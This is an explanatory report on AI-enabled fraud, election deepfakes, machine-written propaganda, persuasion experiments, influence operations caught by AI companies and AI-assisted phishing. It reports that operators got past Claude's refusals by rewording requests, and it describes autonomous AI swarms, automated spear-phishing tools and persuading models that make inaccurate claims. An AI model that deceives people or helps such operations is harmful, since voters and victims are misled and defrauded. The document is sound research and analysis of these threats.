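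Even a perfect count of scams involving AI would not show how much fraud AI causes, because a scammer who uses ChatGPT to tidy up a message might have stolen the same sum without it. The relevant measure is uplift, the extra money that fraudsters take because they have these models, and nobody can observe what they would have taken otherwise. The long-run trend helps little. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT came out that November, and then took three years to double again. Losses could clearly grow rapidly without AI, but growth after 2022 might have slowed more without it.

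### Checking the person instead of the fake

The usual advice is to check a request another way, such as by calling the person back on a number one already has, rather than trying to spot fakes. This is good advice because hearing a voice provides little evidence that it is real. In Ivory and colleagues' experiment with cloned voices, listeners were only about 1.2 times as likely to judge a real voice human as a cloned one. Suppose a colleague who is called back would confirm a genuine request 95% of the time and mistakenly confirm a fraudulent one 1% of the time. Confirmation would then be 95 times as likely for a genuine request as for a fraudulent one. Someone who starts out thinking a request equally likely to be real or fake would be about 55% sure it was real after judging the voice human, and 99% sure after the colleague confirmed it. Better cloning does not weaken this check unless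 the fraudster can answer the real person's telephone.

A question that only the real person could answer can expose an impersonator. ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones* describes how a Ferrari executive stopped a voice-cloning fraud in 2024 by asking about a book the real person had recommended. The FBI suggests that families agree on a secret word. It also tells people to look for distorted hands and listen closely to a caller's tone, though it concedes that a clone can sound nearly identical to the real person. Checking for such flaws will become less useful as the fakes improve.

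Fraudsters try to stop their victims from checking who they are. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) describes callers who keep victims on the line and urge them not to tell their families or banks. They also make a real agency's number appear on the victim's screen, so to check the caller's identity, the victim has to place a new call to a number found independently. The Arup employee made the right check only after sending the money. A company can guard against this by having a second employee confirm each large payment before it goes out, so that the safeguard doesn't depend on one person staying calm.

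Calling back is far less useful when the trusted person never existed. A romance scam victim may have no other number for their new friend, and the scammer would answer any number they did have. A test withdrawal can mislead them too, because the compounds often let victims withdraw small sums at first. Many other scams don't impersonate anyone the victim knows. One accountant who spoke to Gallup worked in an office that confirmed every wire transfer by telephone, but she lost money to a fraudulent advertisement on social media. In such cases, a relative or bank that questions an unusual payment probably helps more than calling back, though neither can do much if the victim has agreed to keep the matter secret.

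## Fabricated recordings in elections

Someone who wants to change an election result has to influence thousands of people, usually within a few days, whereas a fraudster with a cloned voice may need to fool only one. People who fear that deepfakes will change election results assume that someone will make a convincing fake, that it will reach many voters, that they will believe it, that the belief will change how or whether they vote, and that any correction will come too late.

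The first step is now easy, but the others are harder, and the number of affected voters shrinks at each one. Suppose a million people vote in an election and a fake reaches 200,000 of them. If a fifth of those people believe it, that leaves 40,000. If one believer in 20 would change their vote, that leaves 2,000, and if a correction wins back a fifth of them, 1,600 remain. If all 1,600 switch to the main rival, the gap between the two candidates moves by 3,200 votes, or about 0.3 percentage points. If they stay at home instead, it moves by half as much.

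These numbers are invented, and a fake that was three times as effective at two of the steps would move the gap by almost 3 points. But the steps depend on one another. The voters most willing to believe the worst of a candidate mostly oppose that candidate already, so believing a fake changes few of their votes.

### Satire, propaganda and deception

Much of the synthetic media in campaigns is not meant to pass for a real recording. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* reports that AI was not widely used to deceive voters in the 2024 US general election. Most of the examples Brookings collected were open propaganda or satire. Michigan Public (2024) mentions AI portraits of Kamala Harris in Soviet clothing, which presumably appealed most to people who already opposed her.

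Some campaigns also use the technology openly. In 2025 John Reid, the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor of Virginia, debated an AI version of his opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, after she declined to debate him. Hashmi won the election, as Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) recounts. In Indonesia's 2024 election, a video showed the former dictator Suharto endorsing candidates. He had died in 2008, so the video could sway voters only by reviving their old loyalty to him.

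An openly artificial video can still mislead, because viewers may know that the scene is invented and yet assume that it fairly represents what the candidate thinks. Many of the attack ads of 2026 were of this kind, which makes them hard to classify as simply deceptive or honest.

### What makes a political fake believable

The philosopher Tom Sorell argues in *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections* that whether people believe a fake depends more on its context than on its image quality. Some of the most compelling evidence against the film producer Harvey Weinstein was a poor recording from an actress's hidden microphone, and the bad sound made it more convincing because it fitted the story of how she had obtained it. People usually do discreditable things in private, so viewers expect the evidence to be rough, and a sharp, well-lit film of a politician taking a bribe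 might look staged.

Sorell means this as a reason to worry less about better image generators, but it also means weaker models are a concern, because a forger does not need the latest one to fake a muffled recording of a private conversation.

Context can also expose a fake. In a study at MIT's Media Lab, a leading detection program gave a deepfake of Vladimir Putin an 8% chance of being artificial, while human participants put the chance at 70%. RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023) explains that people asked themselves whether Putin would really speak and act that way. The article calls people "remarkably skilled" at spotting fakes. The newer detection experiments contradict this, though most of them used silent clips.

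Sorell also doubts that cheap software is enough to sway an election. A forger has to know which voters are undecided, what concerns them that week and when events offer an opening, and then get the fake into the media those voters use. Activists are often bad at this. Even in Barack Obama's well-organised 2012 campaign, the volunteers who telephoned swing voters were ideologically extreme and misunderstood those voters' priorities. This is a good argument about amateurs, but professional campaigns pay for this knowledge, and in 2026 they began to use deepfakes on a large scale.

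### Experiments on political deepfakes

Sorell cites an experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) as evidence that people do not always believe high-quality deepfakes. They showed each of 2,005 people one of three versions of the video in which Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Two were short clips with no explanation, and the third was the full video, which reveals that it is a deepfake. They then asked participants whether Obama had ever called Trump a "dipshit".

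| Version | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-second clip | 14.9% | about 50% | about 35% |
| 26-second clip | 16.4% | 46.7% | 36.9% |
| Full video with the reveal | 16.9% | 55.6% | 27.5% |

The unexplained clips did not persuade more people than the full video, which revealed the trick. The experiment can't show how many people the clips fooled, because some who answered "yes" may have thought Obama had used the word on another occasion, and no group answered the question without seeing a video. The clips had a clearer effect on doubt, since more people were unsure after watching them than after watching the full video.

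Barari, Lucas and Munger found a much higher rate of belief when they tested invented scandals about the American senator Elizabeth Warren. Nearly half of the people who saw a deepfake of a scandal thought it had happened, but the same story was about as convincing in text or audio. The difference from the Obama result fits Sorell's argument, because a former president swearing at his successor on camera is hard to believe however good the picture is.

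Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, searched for every peer-reviewed study of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories or behaviour. They found 22 among 2,004 papers published up to April 2024. Only six compared deepfakes with other kinds of misinformation, and their results conflict. Two found deepfakes more vivid and credible than text, two found them no more credible, and two found them no better at creating false memories.

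In some of the political experiments, deepfakes of politicians making disrespectful or out-of-character remarks lowered participants' opinions of those politicians. In one case this happened even though participants did not find the video credible, which suggests that a fake can sometimes change attitudes without being believed.

None of the 22 studies measured how people voted, and none followed participants up later. Ching and colleagues point out that the effect could grow or shrink over time. It could grow through what psychologists call a sleeper effect, in which people remember a message but forget their reason for discounting it. By election day, someone who knew on Monday that a clip was fake may remember only what the candidate seemed to say.

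The studies are also a weak guide to current fakes. Only four of the 20 experiments checked how credible their deepfakes were, so a fake that had no effect may have been unconvincing. All 20 predate the video models of 2025 and 2026. They leave the effect on votes uncertain.

### Cases from 2023 to 2025

The most cited case of a fake aimed at an election result comes from Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. The recording appeared during a legally required pause in campaigning, which made it harder to rebut. Šimečka's party finished about five points behind Robert Fico's Smer.

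The recording's timing and subject were close to ideal for a forger. But to explain the whole gap, it would have had to move about one voter in 40 directly from Šimečka's party to Fico's, and nobody has shown that it did. Slovak voters had many other reasons to choose Fico. Though the case gives little reason to think a deepfake decided the election, it is good evidence that someone could exploit the last days of a campaign.

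In January 2024, just before the Democratic presidential primary in New Hampshire, voters received an automated call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them to wait until November to vote. State investigators estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 people got the call. The aim was to lower turnout, which requires less persuasion than changing someone's mind about a candidate. Biden won the primary easily, and the call had limited impact, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

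Researchers found few signs of larger effects elsewhere that year. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election?* reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found almost no evidence that AI had affected Europe's elections. In a review for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found that half had no deceptive purpose. They argued that the makers of the deceptive ones could have produced much the same message cheaply without AI. Their cases came from a journalists' database, which would tend to miss fakes that circulated only in private chats.

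In 2025, campaigns still saw risks in using deepfakes. During New York's mayoral race, Andrew Cuomo posted a deepfake ad attacking his opponent and the eventual winner, Zohran Mamdani, but soon deleted it.

### The American midterms of 2026

That caution faded quickly. Isabel Linzer, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery had helped make it normal. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May 2026, 164 by early September and 220 by 11 October.

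Campaigns spent a final total of $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in 2026, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads. The multiple implies that campaigns spent at most about $62,000 in 2024, so the growth started from a very small base. The 2026 total was also less than 2% of all campaign advertising spending, which a tracking firm had put at more than $10 billion by October.

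These figures include AI-made ads that are not deepfakes, such as one in which the Tooth Fairy complains about the cost of living in New York. They also miss some AI-made ads. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes the count as a minimum, based on news reports, on-screen disclaimers and the researchers' own monitoring.

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most frequent targets. In March the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a video in which he seemed to read his own old social media posts. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reports that he never filmed it. The fake Talarico smiled and added "So true" after a line calling radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat.

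A later ad from James Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, showed Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God was "nonbinary", then drawing on a Bible in crayon. According to Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, the ad was based on remarks Talarico had really made, and it disclosed its use of AI after 20 seconds. Few viewers can have thought the scene was real. A voter could more easily have believed that Talarico had spoken those exact words, or had said them with contempt for Christians. A fact-checker could not have corrected that impression just by announcing that the video was fake.

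Other ads invented more of what they showed. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes a fabricated scene in which Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, plays a board game with cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The group behind the ad said it was based on his public statements and on records about his associates. In Pennsylvania, an AI-generated Governor Josh Shapiro boasted of taking $5 million in political contributions. Ads in Georgia mocked Senator Jon Ossoff's reported spending on hair and makeup by showing him having beauty treatments.

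The El-Sayed ad carried a written and a spoken notice about AI, but the Ossoff ads had neither. A study cited in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) found that more than 70% of AI campaign videos lacked a disclosure.

Talarico won, and Republicans lost heavily across the country. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. The election results don't establish the headline's claim that the ads didn't sway voters. A bad year for one party can hide a small effect in either direction, so Republicans might have lost by more without the ads, or the ads may have backfired. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see the ads, ideally in a campaign that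 chose at random where to run them. The results do rule out the idea that a large supply of deepfakes reliably wins elections for the side that makes them.

### Whether fakes change results

Sceptics argue that a shortage of fakes never limited political misinformation. People mostly accept and share false claims that suit what they already think, and politicians can supply such claims simply by asserting them, without a deepfake. Trump, for example, repeatedly claimed that non-citizens were voting, although such cases are extremely rare. By October 2024 more than half of Americans said they were concerned about non-citizen voting, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Many of the viral fakes of that campaign were cheap fakes.

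Researchers made this argument before good generators existed. In Axios' *Why the deepfakes threat is shallow* (2019), Camille François, who studied Russian disinformation, observed that well-funded campaigns preferred to reuse real divisive material because faking it was "not efficient". Cost is no longer much of a reason to avoid fakes, but real material still has the advantage that nobody can debunk the footage itself.

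The sceptics are probably right about national elections, where most voters have firm loyalties and hundreds of reporters examine any startling clip. Their argument is weaker for close races, since an effect too small for any survey to detect could still decide one. Timing also matters, because a false message about when or where to vote has to mislead people for only a day. Capital News Service's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026) quotes Thessalia Merivaki, an elections expert at Georgetown University, who worries most about fakes that confuse voters shortly before they vote.

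Local elections may be even more vulnerable. In the example of the million voters, the fake reached a fifth of the electorate and a correction undid a fifth of the damage. In a small town, a fake posted in one popular Facebook group might reach four in five voters, with no local newspaper to correct it. With the other numbers unchanged, the gap between the candidates would move by 1.6 points instead of 0.3. But small electorates attract fewer forgers, and neighbours may know the candidate well enough to dismiss the clip. There is little evidence either way, partly because places without reporters have nobody to record the fakes.

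Fakes can also harm candidates without changing any votes. PolitiFact notes that candidates have to spend time answering false stories instead of presenting their own case. The harm is often worse for women. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, found sexual deepfakes of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women. In the weeks before Northern Ireland's 2022 assembly election, strangers shared a pornographic video falsely said to show Cara Hunter, one of the candidates. She won her seat by 14 votes. If she had narrowly lost, nobody could have proved that the video was the cause. Election results also don't show whether other women decided not to stand after seeing what happened to her.

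## Machine-written propaganda and persuasion

Text is easier to fake than video because there is no face or voice to match. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, used to write social media comments claiming that American data centres were raising families' electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely worry about this, and a reader could agree with every word. The writers deceived readers by hiding who they were and why they were writing.

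Fake text is writing that misleads readers about who wrote it, how many people hold the view it expresses, or whether it is true. Text can mislead in only one of these ways, and it isn't fake just because a machine helped write it.

Language models could help a propagandist in three ways. They could cheaply produce a large volume of posts. They could persuade people, through either written messages or conversation. They could also create a false consensus by inventing many people who seem to agree, so that readers misjudge what others think.

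Volume is the easiest goal for propagandists to achieve with generative models. Fear of mass-produced propaganda was one reason OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a single operator in Bangladesh whose program prompted Claude, Anthropic's model, for batches of 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image descriptions. The program produced at least 300 false stories, and a second program could schedule videos on YouTube a month ahead. But Anthropic found no evidence that the material spread beyond the channels that posted it.

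### Can a model change people's minds?

Early experiments tested how persuasive single articles were. In 2024, Goldstein and colleagues found that propaganda written by GPT-3, a model released in 2020, was nearly as persuasive as real covert propaganda. In newer studies, participants argue with a model.

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

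The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved the average participant 11.8 points along the scale compared with the control group, which does not mean that 12% of people changed sides. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which moved readers about 7 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original effect.

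In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates changed people's preferences in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The effects were larger than those researchers usually find for video advertisements, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the result did not depend on concealing the use of AI.

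These studies don't show whether a skilled person would have done as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several groups of people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The debaters chose the issues, had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further the models moved it.

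| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Even so, they did not improve by a statistically clear amount. (Their row compares them only with the models in the same follow-up experiment.)

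A final experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the model increased it by 21 pence.

Good human persuaders may still have advantages that the experiments removed. Everyone typed to strangers, so nobody could use a voice, a face or an existing friendship. The humans could not paste in prepared answers or start typing before the other person had replied. The results are strong evidence about text conversations between strangers, which is also where a covert operator would use a model.

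### Facts, training and personal tailoring

The models' main advantage seems to be how much they can say. In the 2026 experiments, debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of humans and models, those that made more claims changed opinions more. Because the limit changed length, delay and content together, the experiment can't show that the number of claims alone made the difference. But participants' ratings also suggest that the claims mattered, since the limited models' ratings fell most for the strength of their arguments and for how much people felt they had learned.

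The 2025 experiments had already suggested this. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models different instructions and found that telling them to supply facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling them only to be persuasive. Telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values produced a smaller shift than either.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. A separate scoring model learned from past conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points for open-weight models. A small model that could run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist therefore doesn't need to use a leading company's model or get past its safeguards. Making a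 model bigger helped less, adding about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing used to train it.

Personal tailoring added only 0.4 points on average. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on details such as age and party, but no method added as much as one point. This is a good reason to worry less about messages written to fit each person's psychology, but it provides little evidence about the effect of using personal data to choose whom to contact. A campaign that finds undecided voters this way may gain a good deal even if it sends them all the same argument.

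Making the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Overall, fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims as more accurate than not. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts in its arguments, that share was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features would shift people's views by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

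The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More probably, models make false claims because they run out of good facts when they have to produce dozens. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought it had made things up.

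Nature Asia reports that in all three countries Lin and colleagues studied, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for their opponents. Two political scientists who commented on the study noted that this happened even though the models were told to be truthful.

### What happens when people can look away

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid for their time. Outside a survey, most people can ignore a stranger who wants to discuss housing policy for a quarter of an hour. The effect on a whole population depends on how many people take part:

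average shift = share of people reached × shift among those reached

The number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. Suppose 2% of voters have a conversation that moves them 12.9 points, the average effect of the models in part of the 2026 study. That would move the whole electorate by about 0.26 points. A short written message that moves its readers only 7 points but reaches 20% of voters would move the electorate by 1.4 points. The 7 points is probably too high for a post that people scroll past, since participants in the experiment had to look at the message.

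The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the 12.9-point effect had fallen to 1.9 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The boost to donations had also disappeared. In the example, the electorate's lasting shift would be about 0.04 points. A campaign could reduce this problem by waiting until just before an election or by talking to the same people again, though nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

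Reaching voters may become easier. Campaigns already send billions of text messages, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Because these users start the conversation, a chatbot can get their attention more easily than an unknown account can. Whoever controls a popular chatbot could influence more people than someone running thousands of fake profiles. Labelling may also offer little protection. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which telling readers that AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive.

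### Invented crowds

False consensus can persuade without a long conversation, since a reader only has to notice that many people seem to agree. Agreement is good evidence when the people are independent. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that a local hospital is turning patients away, and that a stranger's comment saying so is twice as likely to appear if it is true. Ten independent comments multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the probability to about 91%. If one person wrote all ten, they are no stronger evidence than a single comment, and the probability should rise only to about 2%. A reader who assumes those comments are independent will still reach 91%, by sound reasoning from a false assumption.

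Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026) that agents could make such crowds far more convincing. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories over time, and coordinate towards a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

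An operator would give the system a goal, such as making voters distrust an election commission. Each agent would have its own history, interests and style. Some might spend months discussing football or childcare before they mentioned politics. The software would track which messages drew replies, pass those to other agents and drop the rest. Older networks of automated accounts were easier to catch because they posted the same words at the same times, whereas a swarm's accounts would vary in wording and timing, as real people's do.

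Schroeder and colleagues contrast this with Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, which relied on human workers. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the limits of cost and speed that held such operations back. That is plausible for writing and testing messages, but it is less clear that AI would help those messages reach more people, because a new account still starts with no followers and a platform's ranking software still determines who sees its posts.

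*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) is mostly about what AI swarms could do. It distinguishes them from simple automated accounts and from groups of fake personas that humans still direct. It found in October 2026 that the components were emerging, but that nobody had shown that fully autonomous swarms were in wide use.

### The operations that companies have caught

AI companies can sometimes see an influence operation while its organisers are still building it. Anthropic rates most of the operations it finds on the Breakout Scale, which measures reach from Category 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category 6. OpenAI uses the same scale in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The table compares some cases the two companies reported in August and September 2026.

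| Operation | What it used | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts written to look spontaneous | 1 |
| News network that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites, 8,913 articles, over 300 accounts on X | 2 |
| Commercial election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site | 2 |
| Invented news in Bangladesh | At least 300 stories, for video on three platforms | 3 |
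| False think tank promoted from Russia | A website, social media posts and Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| Pro-Russian content in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts on an FM radio station | 4 |

The French network published in about 20 languages but got little response from real readers. The operation with the highest rating had a radio station. Anthropic found that material generally reached the most real people when state media distributed it. This suggests that the hard part of propaganda is finding an audience, and that being able to produce text easily does little to help. A high category doesn't prove influence, because the scale doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. The Bangladeshi operation reached Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several platforms.

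AI was often a minor part of the deception. One fake think tank claimed famous scholars as its experts and published an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. Of 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts advertising the site. Most of those posts got few views, though the related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

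Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, reported in May 2026 that influence operators used AI for research, writing and translation but had not gained any breakthrough ability from it. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that by September the group saw attackers, including influence operators, moving towards AI agents.

None of the operations in the table clearly meets the full definition of a swarm. The Malaysian platform had many lasting accounts, but its operators set targets from a dashboard. The Bangladeshi program needed little supervision, but it mass-produced content rather than running characters that responded to one another. Another operation, which Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, came closer in some ways. Its members shared an agent that stored instructions in long-term memory and could keep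 producing content without a person directing each session.

That operation also shows that a measure of reach can miss the danger to individuals. Its agent read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts to learn his style, then talked to his contacts inside Iran from a copy of his account. Anthropic rated the operation Category 2, but even a few deceived contacts could face serious danger if they revealed something to the wrong person.

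The companies' reports probably understate the overall threat. They cover only operations that used the companies' own models and that the companies caught, often early, so they would not include someone running an open-weight model on their own computers. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the data centres that the Chinese comments criticised. Still, an operation that swayed many people would have to be visible to them, so outside researchers would have a chance to notice it even if no AI company did.

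Model refusals have hindered some operators. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT would not help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But when Claude refused some requests from the Malaysian platform's operators, they negotiated milder wording and kept building. Much of the work in an influence operation, such as translating an article or formatting a list of accounts, looks innocent when each task is requested separately.

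### Ghostwriters, labelled chatbots and a secret experiment

A politician who reads out a speech written by an unnamed aide or by ChatGPT doesn't usually deceive anyone in a way that matters, because the politician adopts the words and has to answer for them. In the definition of fake text, "who wrote it" should therefore mean whose view the text expresses and who takes responsibility for it, regardless of who typed it.

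Ghostwriting becomes deceptive when it hides who is behind the text. Anthropic describes how an operator it linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates used Claude to write testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. The operator made sure neither speech mentioned the Emirates. Even if the speakers believed every word, their audience would have taken them for independent witnesses, unaware that a government with a stake in Sudan's war was behind the testimony.

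A campaign chatbot that identifies itself as a chatbot does not mislead voters about who wrote its messages or how many people are behind them. It can still give voters false information, perhaps without the campaign intending it, because models make errors even when instructed to be truthful. If every such error counted as fake text, honest mistakes by human canvassers would count too. It seems better to reserve the term for cases where the publisher knows the claims are false or doesn't care whether they are. This would include a campaign that learns its chatbot gets three claims in ten wrong and keeps it running because it wins votes.

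In an experiment in late 2024 and early 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some were written in the voice of invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The forum's users and moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended.

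The comments were fake text but not propaganda, because the researchers wanted to measure persuasion, not promote a cause. A survivor's account of an assault is evidence in an argument about assault, so readers who gave weight to the invented account were relying on something that never happened. The experiment was scientifically attractive because it tested persuasion on people who weren't being paid to listen. But users of that forum have asked to hear opposing arguments, so even a large effect there would be weak evidence about people who haven't. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not tell participants in their 2026 experiments whether they were talking to a person or a machine, but those participants had agreed to take part in research.

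## Generative models in cyberattacks

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system without permission, usually to spy, steal data or cause damage. Many attacks begin with fake text, such as a phishing email with a harmful link. Models that write code and run software tools can also help an attacker long after someone clicks the link.

### Uplift, automation and autonomy

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with a model than without it. Automation is the share of the work that the model does instead of a person. Autonomy is how much the model decides for itself, such as what to try next or which computer to enter.

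A model that explains to a beginner how a type of attack works may provide a lot of uplift but no automation, because the beginner still has to carry out every step. A model that writes one program for an attacker automates that step, but it has little autonomy if a person checks the program and decides what happens next. A model that runs a whole operation is highly automated and autonomous, but it may provide little uplift to skilled spies who could have carried out the operation themselves.

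Skilled attackers can gain from automation even if it makes each attack less likely to succeed, because it lets them attack more targets. Suppose a team can attack three organisations a month and has a 20% chance of getting into each. It can expect 0.6 break-ins a month. With AI agents it can attack 30 organisations a month, but the agents are less skilled and the chance falls to 15%. The team can now expect 4.5 break-ins a month, 7.5 times as many.

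### Researching the target and getting in

An intrusion usually has four stages. The attackers research the target, get in, move from the first computer to more valuable ones, and then steal data or do damage.

Researching a phishing target takes time because the useful facts about a person are scattered across many websites. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that searched the web for information about particular people, wrote a profile of each one and used it to write them a phishing email (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, 2024). The tool's research was accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and it produced an inaccurate profile for 4% of participants.

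The researchers then tested the emails on 101 people, recruited mainly around universities for a study of "targeted marketing emails". They randomly divided participants into four groups and recorded who clicked a link. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary phishing email, 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for the tool's emails and 56% when a person helped the tool.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) found that phishing emails written by GPT-4 did much worse than those people wrote using an expert method. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California.

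| Trial | Ordinary phishing | Human experts | Model alone | Model with human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% | 43–81% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 12% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Heiding and Lermen | not tested | not tested | 11% | not tested |

The 2024 result is the best evidence that a model can match an expert, but it is imprecise. With about 25 people in each group, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%. The comparison also favoured the model, because the experts wrote a single email for their whole group while the tool wrote a different one for each person. An expert who spent an hour on each target might have done better, but few attackers could do that for thousands of people. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large audiences.

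The older volunteers each received one to three emails, and 12 of them clicked at least once. That was 12 clicks from 268 emails, or about 4.5%. These emails came from templates, with no research on the individual, and there was no human-written email to compare them with, so the lower rate doesn't mean that models had got worse at phishing. Heiding and Lermen call the people who clicked "compromised", which is too strong, since a click is only the first thing an attacker needs.

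Newer studies mostly measure opinions. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found machine-written emails less suspicious than real phishing emails, and the better an email fitted its recipient, the less suspicious it seemed. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) varied how much workplace detail a model put into its messages, but asked people only whether they would open the link. People may be more careful in a survey about emails than when busy at work, so neither study can replace a count of real clicks.

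Attackers can also get in without deceiving anyone by exploiting a vulnerability, a software flaw that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended. According to Bengio and colleagues, the evidence that AI provides real help is particularly strong here. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, as well as some that nobody had planted. But models in tests can read the target's source code, which attackers often cannot do, and good results with the code do not reliably carry over to attacks without it.

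### Moving through the network, theft and damage

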